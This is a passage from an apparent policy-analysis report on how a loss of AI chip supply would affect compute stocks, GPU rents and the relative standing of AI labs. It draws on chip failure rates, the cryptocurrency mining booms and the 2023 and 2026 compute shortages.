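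Nvidia replies that old chips move to less demanding work, such as running models instead of training them. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* makes the same case and calls a life of two to three years incorrect, though it expects accounting lives to shrink from six years to five. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar doubted that enough buyers exist for so many used chips and noted that the hourly rent of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025. Rents for old chips then rose during the 2026 shortage, which weakens that evidence.

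This economic dispute matters less in a supply shock. Kshirsagar's argument depends on a continuing supply of better chips that compete with old ones for electricity and customers. If that supply stopped, operators would have no new chips to replace their H100s and would have strong reason to keep them running.

Epoch AI puts a chip's median life at the frontier at 3.9 years, based on only five designs, from Nvidia's V100 onward, whose individual times ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. This figure also reflects how soon labs move on when they can buy something better. Without new chips, labs would have to train frontier models on designs they would otherwise have replaced.

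### How much of the stock would survive

If a constant fraction r of chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. The table compares this share with the growth developers would have expected, assuming, as before, that the stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year. All figures are relative to the stock on the day deliveries stop completely.

| Years without new chips | Left at 3% failures a year | Left at 9% failures a year | Planned stock |
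|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 91% | 250% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 625% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 1,563% |

Failures remove far fewer chips than the halt keeps from being added. After one year at the higher failure rate, failures have removed 9% of the original stock, while new chips would have added 150%, about 17 times as much. For each year of the halt, failures add about five weeks of delay at a 9% rate and 12 days at a 3% rate.

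The loss is still large in absolute terms. Roughly 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. Losing 9% of them would remove 1.4 million, more than the planned size of the Colossus 2 data center, and losing 3% would remove about 480,000.

In the Taiwan case, a tenth of the planned chips still arrive, which adds 15% to the stock over the year. That is more than would fail at either rate, so the world would end the year with slightly more working compute than it had at the start.

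Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, a halt in deliveries would remove little compute at first, because most of the stock is new. If the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, as in the past, only about 10% of the working stock would be more than two years old when deliveries stopped, so 90% would survive the first year. After two years 64% would be left, and after three years none. The dispute over physical lifespans therefore has little effect on the forecast for a one-year outage, but in a three-year halt it could make the difference between losing a tenth of the world's AI compute and losing all of it.

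### How operators could stretch a fleet

To make chips last longer, operators could run them more slowly or leave them idle more often. The anonymous architect suggested lighter use, and Titan's record supports the idea that heat and heavy work shorten a GPU's life. But slowing a chip gives up compute now to save some later. Suppose, optimistically, that a 10% cut in speed halved the failure rate from 9% to 4.5%. The slowed fleet would have less working capacity than a full-speed fleet for the first two years, and its total output would take about four and a half years to catch up. Slowing the chips would therefore make little sense in an outage that operators expected to last a year. Better cooling would avoid this trade-off.

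Keeping old chips past their normal retirement costs much less. Titan was still usable when Oak Ridge replaced it with a more efficient machine. In the Taiwan case, data centers built for chips that never arrived would have spare power, so operators could keep old hardware running without displacing anything. But the gain would be small at first. If operators normally retired chips after five years, only about 1.5% of all the compute ever delivered would reach that age in the first year of a halt, rising to 15% over three years.

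Spare servers keep large jobs running but don't add compute. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 60 servers, with four more in reserve, that had a hardware problem almost every week. Cui and colleagues estimated that jobs on larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than they used, because each server was unavailable about 0.5% of the time. Cutting that to 0.1% would reduce the need for spares by three quarters. During a shortage, chips held in reserve could otherwise be doing useful work, so faster repairs would be more valuable than they are now.

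Software could save even more in the largest training runs. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional run on about 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover each time, so only 44% of its time would be productive. They divided the GPUs into groups that could keep training while one group restarted, which raised the productive share to 80%. In a run that large, the improvement is enough to offset six years of chip losses at 9% a year. Most jobs would gain much less. At 32,000 GPUs, conventional recovery wasted only 3% to 5% of GPU time. A lab that already had the better software would gain nothing more.

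Operators could also take parts from broken servers. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail. GPUs were the root cause in 28% of the diagnosed cases, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe faults in 15%, with the rest spread over network cards, power supplies and other parts. Many of these servers probably contained eight working GPUs, and a server with one dead GPU would still have seven that could be reused. Newer systems may be harder to salvage. Kokolis and colleagues expected the whole rack to become the unit of repair with Nvidia's GB200 generation, whose most common version has 72 GPUs per rack.

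HBM would probably be the first component to run out. It caused 23% of interruptions in Meta's newer job, more than any other cause, up from 17% in the Llama 3 run. Recent Nvidia GPUs can replace a failing row of memory with a spare one, and Cui and colleagues found that this and related protections kept the GPU usable after 71% of uncorrectable errors. But the spare rows are limited, and technicians can't replace HBM like an ordinary memory module because it sits in the same package as the processor. Even if South Korean factories kept making HBM during a disruption in Taiwan, the new memory couldn't be used to repair GPUs whose built-in memory had failed.

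Ordinary memory, storage drives and power supplies would be easier to find, since many manufacturers outside Taiwan make them. Server processors and network chips would be harder to find, because TSMC makes many of those too. A parts shortage could also stall repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with the vendor having to repair many of the failures. Without replacement GPUs, a vendor could fix only some of those machines, and operators would have to take the missing parts from other servers.

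## What the cryptocurrency mining booms did to GPU supply

The calculations so far show how much compute the world would have after a shock, but not who would get it or what they would pay. Two cryptocurrency booms, in 2017–18 and 2020–22, offer some evidence on both. Cryptocurrency miners bought so many graphics cards (consumer boards built around a GPU) that prices rose far above list price and other buyers often found none for sale.

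### Why miners wanted GPUs

Ethereum, the network behind the coin ether, used to run on proof of work. Miners' computers competed to solve a puzzle, and the winner added the next batch of transactions to a shared record and received new coins. A miner's chance of winning depended on its share of the network's hashrate, the number of guesses that all the computers made per second. Bitcoin mining works similarly, but specialized chips had displaced GPUs there by about 2013. Ethereum's puzzle relied heavily on fast access to memory, which suited GPUs, as the market analyst Jon Peddie explains in *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*.

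A miner could easily work out what a card was worth. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, gives a simple model in which new miners keep entering until a card costs as much as it will earn:

card price = a × H × E × T

Here H is the card's hashrate, E is the price of ether, T is how long the miner expects to use the card, and a is the ether earned per unit of hashrate. The model leaves out electricity, but *Green NFTs* (2022) includes it and reaches a similar result, that easy entry pushes miners' total costs up to their total revenue.

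In September 2021, an Nvidia RTX 3080 mining ether earned about $11.75 a day before electricity costs. At that rate, the card would have paid for itself in two months at its list price of $699, and in less than five months at that summer's average resale price of $1,661. A miner could therefore pay more than twice the list price and still expect a profit if ether held its value.

Wilson tested the model on three months of daily prices. When ether rose 1%, the price of the RTX 3080 rose 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti rose 0.19%. These two cards gave miners the most hashrate for their money. The prices of two less economical cards had no significant link with the price of ether. This fits the model's prediction about which cards miners would compete for, but the model also implies that the prices of those cards should rise by the full 1%. Ether explained only about 8% of the daily variation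 in the RTX 3080's price, so other buyers and slow adjustment also mattered.

### The first boom and its unsold cards

Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data* reports that miners bought more than three million cards for $776 million in 2017, and that Nvidia's rival AMD gained the most. That works out at about $260 a card.

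Some scientists could not get the GPUs they needed. In early 2018 Dan Werthimer, chief scientist at the Berkeley SETI Research Center, wanted new GPUs to search for alien signals at two observatories. The BBC's *Crypto-currency craze 'hinders search for alien life'* quotes him as saying that the center had the money but vendors had no GPUs. The team behind HERA, a radio telescope in South Africa, had budgeted about $500 per GPU and found three months later that the price had doubled. The team covered the difference, about $32,000, from its contingency fund.

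Miners and astronomers faced the same prices, but miners' income rose with the price of ether. A security specialist told the BBC that a set of 12 or 24 GPUs could earn back its cost in six months. PBS noted that the astronomers depended on grant budgets they had written months or years earlier.

Coin prices fell in 2018 and miners stopped buying. By the end of October, more than 12 weeks' worth of Nvidia's mid-range cards sat unsold, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO*. Miners were only partly responsible for the surplus. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that makers of gaming computers had ordered more cards than they needed to make sure they got enough, so some of the apparent demand came from the shortage itself.

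Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reported that Nvidia planned to suspend production of some parts to let the market recover. The company also delayed increasing production of several new products. Analysts had expected revenue of $3.4 billion in the quarter to January 2019. Nvidia forecast about $2.7 billion in November and later cut that to $2.2 billion, Data Center Dynamics reported. Gaming revenue that quarter was 45% lower than a year earlier, and Nvidia wrote down $128 million of inventory, according to bit-tech (2019). "We were as surprised as anyone else," said its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia also blamed a weak economy and slow gaming sales in China, so mining does not explain the whole fall.

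### The second boom

In the second boom, ether rose from $240 to a peak of about $4,000 in the year to May 2021. This boom is harder to interpret because people stuck at home during the pandemic also wanted better computers, and a general chip shortage limited how many cards manufacturers could make.

Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) includes average prices from near the peak, and that summer Wilson collected prices for unused cards on StockX, another resale site.

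| Nvidia card | List price at launch | eBay, early May 2021 | StockX, June–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $3,140 | $2,308 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $2,235 | $1,661 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,421 | $1,103 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,416 | $1,027 |

Cards sold for 2 to 3.5 times their list price in May and 1.5 to 2.5 times in the summer. The RTX 3090 and RTX 3070 carried large premiums even though their prices did not follow the price of ether from day to day, so miners were probably not the only cause, although gamers who could not find an RTX 3080 may have bid up the other models.

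Nobody knows how many cards miners bought. Peddie estimated that miners and speculators took about 25% of the desktop cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 cards worth $500 million. Peddie compared the number of cards sold per new PC with the long-run trend and attributed the excess to mining, since miners rarely buy whole PCs. This method would also attribute to mining the cards that gamers bought to upgrade old computers during lockdown. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) cites a lower figure for Ethereum miners alone, at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022.

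Estimates of spending are even further apart. Wccftech, citing Bloomberg, puts it at about $15 billion from 2021 to mid-2022. That averages $2.5 billion a quarter over six quarters, five times Peddie's figure for early 2021. Resale markups could account for part of the gap. Peddie noted that the chip companies received little of the extra money, most of which went to retailers and speculators, some of whom used automated programs to buy cards as soon as they appeared online.

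### How Nvidia tried to ration its cards

Nvidia wanted to sell to miners without losing its gaming customers. It had launched a separate line of mining cards in 2017, and it tried again in 2021 with cards that had no video output. The fastest made 164 million guesses per second, compared with 120–130 million for the best gaming card. Nvidia also added a limiter to its gaming cards that slowed ether mining. The retailer Best Buy sold cards only in stores, one per customer. AMD did not restrict mining, on the grounds that miners were customers too.

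Miners bought few of Nvidia's mining cards. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, the cards brought in $550 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, compared with $12.5 billion for gaming products. Sales of the mining cards fell from $421 million in the first half of that year to $24 million in the last quarter. The cards could ease the shortage for gamers only if they used chips or factory capacity that gaming cards could not.

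The limiter reduced mining speeds. The RTX 3080 Ti and RTX 3070 Ti, which went on sale in June 2021, mined much more slowly than the older and otherwise weaker cards they were based on. But the limiter could not affect cards that Nvidia had already sold without it, and its effect on prices is unclear. Resale prices dropped after May 2021, but so did the price of ether. Resale prices dropped again in January 2022, by which time nearly all new desktop cards of that generation had the limiter, but ether fell from about $3,700 to $2,700 around the same time. Tom's Hardware attributed the second drop in resale prices mainly to lower mining profits.

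Mining cards and limiters didn't protect Nvidia from another crash like the one in 2018, although Peddie predicted in 2021 that they would. Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $1.83 billion for the quarter to January 2023, down 46% from a year earlier, which was almost the same percentage fall as four years before.

Rationing by use was difficult partly because Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners, though it had some idea. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that sales staff, especially in China, had reported heavy mining demand in 2017, and that employees' estimates also indicated this. Nvidia's quarterly reports mentioned mining as a source of sales for its special mining cards but not for its gaming cards, although it also contributed significantly to growth in gaming sales. The SEC found that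 this misled investors about how likely the growth was to last. Nvidia paid $5.5 million in May 2022 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### What happened to the cards after mining ended

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, in which people who put up ether as a deposit check the transactions, and GPUs have no role. Just before the change, the network was making about 874 trillion guesses per second, equivalent to the output of nine million RTX 3080s.

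Miners could move to smaller coins, but those networks paid out much less, and each new arrival reduced everyone else's share. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to these coins at the peak, and at least 12% was still mining five months later. By then, the same amount of computing earned about an eighth of what it had earned on Ethereum. Some miners carried on because they hoped coin prices would rise or because they used the heat from their machines at home.

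Used cards lost much of their value before Ethereum switched away from mining, because the switch was widely expected. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) charts the collapse in eBay sale prices. In June, Fortune (2022) reported that falling coin prices might be leading miners to sell their hardware. Wilson found an earlier sign: the link between ether and the price of the RTX 3060 Ti was no longer significant by December 2021.

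These cheap cards were of little use to frontier labs. An RTX 3080 had 10 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100, and lacked the fast connections that let thousands of data-center chips train one model together. The mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE moved GPUs to AI and other heavy computing, but Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses. CoreWeave, which began as an ether miner, became a large AI cloud provider mainly by buying new data-center GPUs. Such companies probably benefited more from their experience running GPUs and their access to cheap power than from their old cards. In the data-center case, mining sites with large power connections might similarly house some of the replacement chips, once operators had added suitable cooling and networks.

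### How far the precedent applies to a loss of supply

Factories kept making GPUs during the mining booms. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61% in the fiscal year to January 2022, and the cards that miners bought could return to the market. In the Taiwan case, manufacturers would never make the missing chips, so there would be no similar stock to return. High prices could move existing chips between users, but they could not restart a damaged fab.

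The Taiwan case is also far larger. Suppose miners took a quarter of the cards in 2021 and this alone doubled the price. If price kept responding to supply at the same proportional rate, a 90% loss of supply would raise it more than 250-fold. Buyers would stop buying long before that, so we cannot use the booms to forecast prices for a shock of this size.

Miners would pay no more for a card than they expected it to earn in coins, but an AI lab that feared losing to a rival might pay more for a chip than it expected the chip to earn. Cloud companies and labs also buy most data-center chips in bulk under contract, whereas gamers and small miners bought cards one at a time. In an AI shortage, much of the remaining supply might therefore never reach an open market, and buyers without contracts might face long waits as well as high prices.

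Nvidia would find it easier to ration chips among a few dozen large customers than among millions of anonymous ones. But it would still have trouble rationing them by use, because it can count the chips a cloud company receives without knowing whether they train a frontier model, serve hospitals or sit in a warehouse. The resale profits of 2021 also suggest that if Nvidia kept its prices down during a shortage, the benefit would go to whoever received the chips, and some of those buyers could profit by renting them out at the market rate.

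Over-ordering could be worse in an AI shock, since a lab has more to lose from running short than a maker of gaming computers does. It would also make recovery harder to plan. In the second boom, Nvidia increased its purchase and supply obligations, which also covered data-center products, from $2.5 billion to $9 billion in the year to January 2022. A year later, its quarterly gaming revenue was down by almost half. That experience gives chip suppliers another reason to doubt that a full order book reflects real demand after a disruption in Taiwan, which makes a slow recovery more likely.

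## What the AI compute shortages of 2023 and 2026 did to prices and labs

The AI industry has had two chip shortages since ChatGPT appeared. They are a better guide to a supply shock than the mining booms, because the buyers were AI labs and cloud companies and the chips were those used to train frontier models. Most of the evidence comes from price surveys and executives' remarks. Companies that sell compute and labs that raise money to buy it have reason to overstate demand.

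### The H100 shortage of 2023

In 2023, a shortage of advanced packaging limited the supply of Nvidia's H100 chips just as ChatGPT's success raised demand. Buyers waited months for delivery, and Nvidia chose whose orders to fill first. Companies that build servers around the chips sharply raised their profit margins, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

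Companies that couldn't buy H100s could try to rent them. In 2023, a one-year contract cost about $3 per GPU per hour, but short-term rentals cost far more. The Boston Consulting Group article *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026) puts the peak at around $8 in early 2024. Rents then fell for more than a year as supply caught up. In autumn 2025, most observers expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came into use.

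### How rents rose in 2026

The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to an index from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month.

Demand was the main cause. AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, use much more compute than chatbots do, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. Supply also played a part. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon planned installations.

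By March, on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long commitment, had sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Some customers paid Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip. Others divided up the clusters they had rented and sublet the parts. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

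B200 rents climbed for much longer. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that they rose on the Ornn index from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Over the same weeks, the extra cost of renting a B200 instead of an H200, the best chip of the previous generation, grew from $0.28 an hour to $1.80, so customers evidently did not see old and new chips as interchangeable. A post on a Chinese investor forum, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), gives figures from the same index that imply a peak of about $9.95 on November 8, more than four times the early March rent.

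SemiAnalysis noted in the spring, however, that Nvidia and TSMC, at the start of the supply chain, had barely raised their prices in response to the boom. TSMC instead rationed its capacity by choosing among customers. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more, while reserving some for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

### Why price indexes disagree

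Compute has no single market price, and SemiAnalysis' two measures of H100 rents moved very differently during the shortage. One is the survey of one-year contracts. The other is a composite index that combines survey data with prices collected continuously from cloud companies and marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds the most weight (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). The table shows both in dollars per GPU-hour, along with on-demand prices. The ranges cover the middle half of prices.

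| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Between October and March, the composite index fell by 1% while the contract index rose by 38%. A likely reason is that cloud companies seldom change their posted on-demand prices. When demand surges, their machines fill up first, and the posted price may stay the same for months, even if nobody can rent at that price. Large clouds are especially slow to change prices. According to TrendForce, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while smaller competitors cut theirs.

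Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals at specialized AI clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Contract length, cluster size and the quality of the network connecting the chips affect the price too.

Combining figures from two indexes can therefore produce a trend that never happened. Ornn's index for the B200 was $2.31 in early March 2026, while Silicon Data's was above $5 in the middle of the month. Anyone who treated these as one series would conclude that the price had more than doubled in two weeks.

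According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 rental contract in April 2026 was about the same as in mid-2024 and lower than in 2023. This does not support CNAS's claim in May 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

### How clouds and labs rationed compute

Cloud companies used the shortage to demand higher prices and longer commitments. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Other providers asked for larger upfront payments, and some of the biggest stopped renting out single servers.

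The leading labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They also renewed their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. For most of 2026, almost no rentals of under three years were available, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service. A startup with money but no long contract might find no chips to bid on.

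Labs then had to ration compute among their own users. Most subscribers paid a flat fee, so at first the labs limited use instead of raising prices. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, but left their weekly allowances unchanged. This encouraged people to move work to quieter hours. AI companies' other methods included queues and deliberately slowed service, according to Belt and Thomas.

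AI companies soon began dropping flat fees for business customers. In April, Anthropic started moving these customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, and linked the change to the compute shortage. OpenAI began charging by the token for its coding tool Codex the same month, and GitHub tightened the limits on its Copilot assistant days later.

Tokens became cheaper, though. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose by 48%. More efficient models and software may have covered part of the difference, but competition kept labs from passing higher rents on to users. After a sudden loss of chips, users might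 therefore notice tighter limits before higher prices.

### What the labs gave up

OpenAI made the most visible cuts. On March 24, 2026, it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute when explaining the closure. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped plans for video in ChatGPT. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users.

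Video was an obvious thing to cut. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* explains that each clip took minutes to generate and needed far more processing than text or images. But Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* that Sora also earned too little to justify its use of compute and that competing video models were better. OpenAI might therefore have closed it even with plenty of chips.

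In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was limiting use of its products and holding back new features and models because it lacked compute. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2026 that it was making "very tough trades" about what not to pursue. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the most intense arguments inside the company were about which team got compute. Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* cites a report that OpenAI's profit margins fell in 2025 because it had to buy expensive compute at the last minute.

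Anthropic's limits at busy times inconvenienced its customers and presumably reduced its revenue. Google reportedly could not secure enough manufacturing capacity to meet its 2026 TPU target, and industry analysts cut their production forecast from four million chips to three million. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that demand had again exceeded supply "across workloads." However, Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, so Hood's remark is weaker evidence of a chip shortage.

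None of these companies named a training run that it had delayed or shrunk for lack of chips. Labs rarely publish their training schedules, so this is only weak evidence that no run was affected. Altman's remark about holding back models could refer to finished models that OpenAI lacked the chips to serve.

The one clear example of a company trying to protect training is from late 2026, when Elon Musk publicly offered to rent GB300s from other companies to run SpaceX's Grok models for users. SpaceX could then train on all the Colossus 2 chips it had not rented to others. Musk wanted only chips that were already powered and online. If other labs have the same priorities, a supply shock would be less effective as a pause than the loss of total compute suggests.

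### The market eases in November 2026

The shortage showed its first clear signs of easing in late November. SpaceX, which rents out many of its chips, had been charging $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips in small clusters. It cut the price to between $10 and $12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new customers for rental from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

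SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, and attributed this to new supply. Nvidia was working with several cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts. New US export rules had also freed about 300 megawatts previously rented to overseas customers, enough to power some 144,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis's conversion rate. Cutting off one group of users had made chips easier for everyone else to get, as it would in the one-sided case.

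Some of the earlier demand may have been precautionary. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December, citing brokers, that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers.

The easing was uneven, however. Musk said rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but still rising for large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in saying this, but frontier training does need large clusters. In the last week of November, B200 rents rose by 4.7% while B300 rents fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even after falling from its November peak, Ornn's B200 index stood at $9.07, nearly four times its level in early March.

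### What a sudden cut would do to rents

The 2026 shortage arose because demand grew faster than supply, which kept growing throughout. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025. The shortage therefore shows how companies ration compute when they can't expand as quickly as they want, but not what they do when they have to shut down work already running.

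Simple economics can give a rough idea of what would happen to prices. After a shock, rents would rise until customers wanted only as much compute as remained. How far they would have to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers react to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in price reduces the amount of compute that customers want by about 0.5%. If e stays constant,

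new rent / old rent = (compute wanted at the old rent / compute available)^(1/e)

In the data-center case, 90% of the compute remains. With an elasticity of 0.5, rents would rise by a factor of (1/0.9)^2 = 1.23, or 23%.

For the Taiwan case, suppose that demand at the old rent would have grown in line with the planned stock. After a year, the world has 46% of the compute it had planned, and the same elasticity gives (1/0.46)^2, or 4.7 times the old rent. Other elasticities give very different answers:

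| Elasticity | Data-center case, first day | Taiwan case, after 3 months | Taiwan case, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 times the old rent | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.11 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.23 times | 1.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.2 | 1.69 times | 2.8 times | 49 times |

We can't tell from the 2026 record which row is right. The 38% rise in one-year H100 rents would fit an elasticity of 1 if demand at the old rent had outgrown supply by 38%, or 0.2 if the gap had been only 7%. We don't know the gap because we can't observe how much compute customers would have rented at the old price. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could make, but double orders may have inflated that figure.

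SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)," which suggests an elasticity below 1. It reasoned that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers stopped renting. The same reasoning makes a 49-fold increase implausible, since most uses would stop being worthwhile long before that.

Customers also react more strongly when they have time to adjust. Phillips quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who found that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, because cheaper models could do much of the work. After a sudden cut, some customers would probably switch to smaller models within weeks or months, which would help rents fall back after an initial jump in the data-center case. In the Taiwan case, rents could keep rising even as customers adapted, because the gap between planned and actual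 compute would widen every month.

Long contracts could make the first jump much larger than the table suggests. The calculation assumes every user faces the new price, but a lab with a five-year lease at a fixed rent does not. Suppose only a tenth of the world's compute were open to new renters, and the tenth lost in the data-center case had all been on long leases to labs. Those labs would have to look for replacements in the open tenth, where existing renters already used every chip. Demand there would be twice the supply, and with an elasticity of 0.5, rents would quadruple instead of rising by 23%.

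At such rents, companies with long leases might sublet some of their chips, as a few did in early 2026, which would lower the price. There may be a fair amount to sublet. Belt and Thomas cite an estimate that some businesses use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they own or rent. But companies that hold spare chips as insurance against a shortage might be least willing to sublet them during one.

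## Which AI labs would gain or lose ground

A supply shock would affect AI labs differently, depending in large part on how much compute each lab already used, who owned the chips, and how soon the owner could take them back. We can learn some of this in advance from data on ownership and leases, but not which agreements would hold in a crisis.

### How much compute each lab has

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading American labs were using at the end of 2025. The last column of the table converts each lab's shortfall into time, with a version of the formula for the delay after a shock:

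gap in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln g

The growth rate g is again 2.5 times a year, so the gap is the time a lab would need to reach OpenAI's end-2025 compute if its own compute grew as fast as the world's stock.

| Lab | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1 month |
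| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 7 months |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 14 months |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centers use, which let Epoch AI estimate how many chips it has, but nobody outside Google knows exactly how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. If the median estimate for OpenAI is right, DeepMind could have been anywhere from seven months behind to five months ahead.

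The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's total. A rival's estimate could be biased, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that spending may have been lower relative to capacity because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. If Anthropic also had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have been 11 months behind.

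The ranking of AI labs by compute may have changed during 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute, while SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, expanded Colossus 2 but rented out many of its chips.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, although Anthropic probably started the year with about a third less compute than OpenAI.

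### How a shock would change the gap

A lab with a third of the leader's compute is ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.2 years behind. If deliveries to both labs stop, the leader still has three times as much compute, so the formula still gives 1.2 years. But the follower's compute can't grow until deliveries resume, so if the freeze lasts a year, the follower would reach the leader's original level 2.2 years after the freeze began.

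Now suppose that only the leader loses half its compute. It then has 1.5 times as much as the follower. The gap falls by 9 months to ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months, even though the follower has added no chips.

Losing the same number of chips hurts a small lab more. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had each lost 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have lost 17% of its compute and SpaceXAI 49%. The gap between them would have grown from 14 months to 20.

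In the Taiwan case, a few suppliers could change the order of the labs by choosing who gets the few chips that still arrive. In an outage that began at the end of 2025, those chips would amount to about 2.4 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the time. If OpenAI got all of them, SpaceXAI would end the year more than two years behind. If SpaceXAI got all of them, it would end the year seven months ahead, though neither allocation is likely.

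### Owners and renters

The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total, mainly because of its own TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used.

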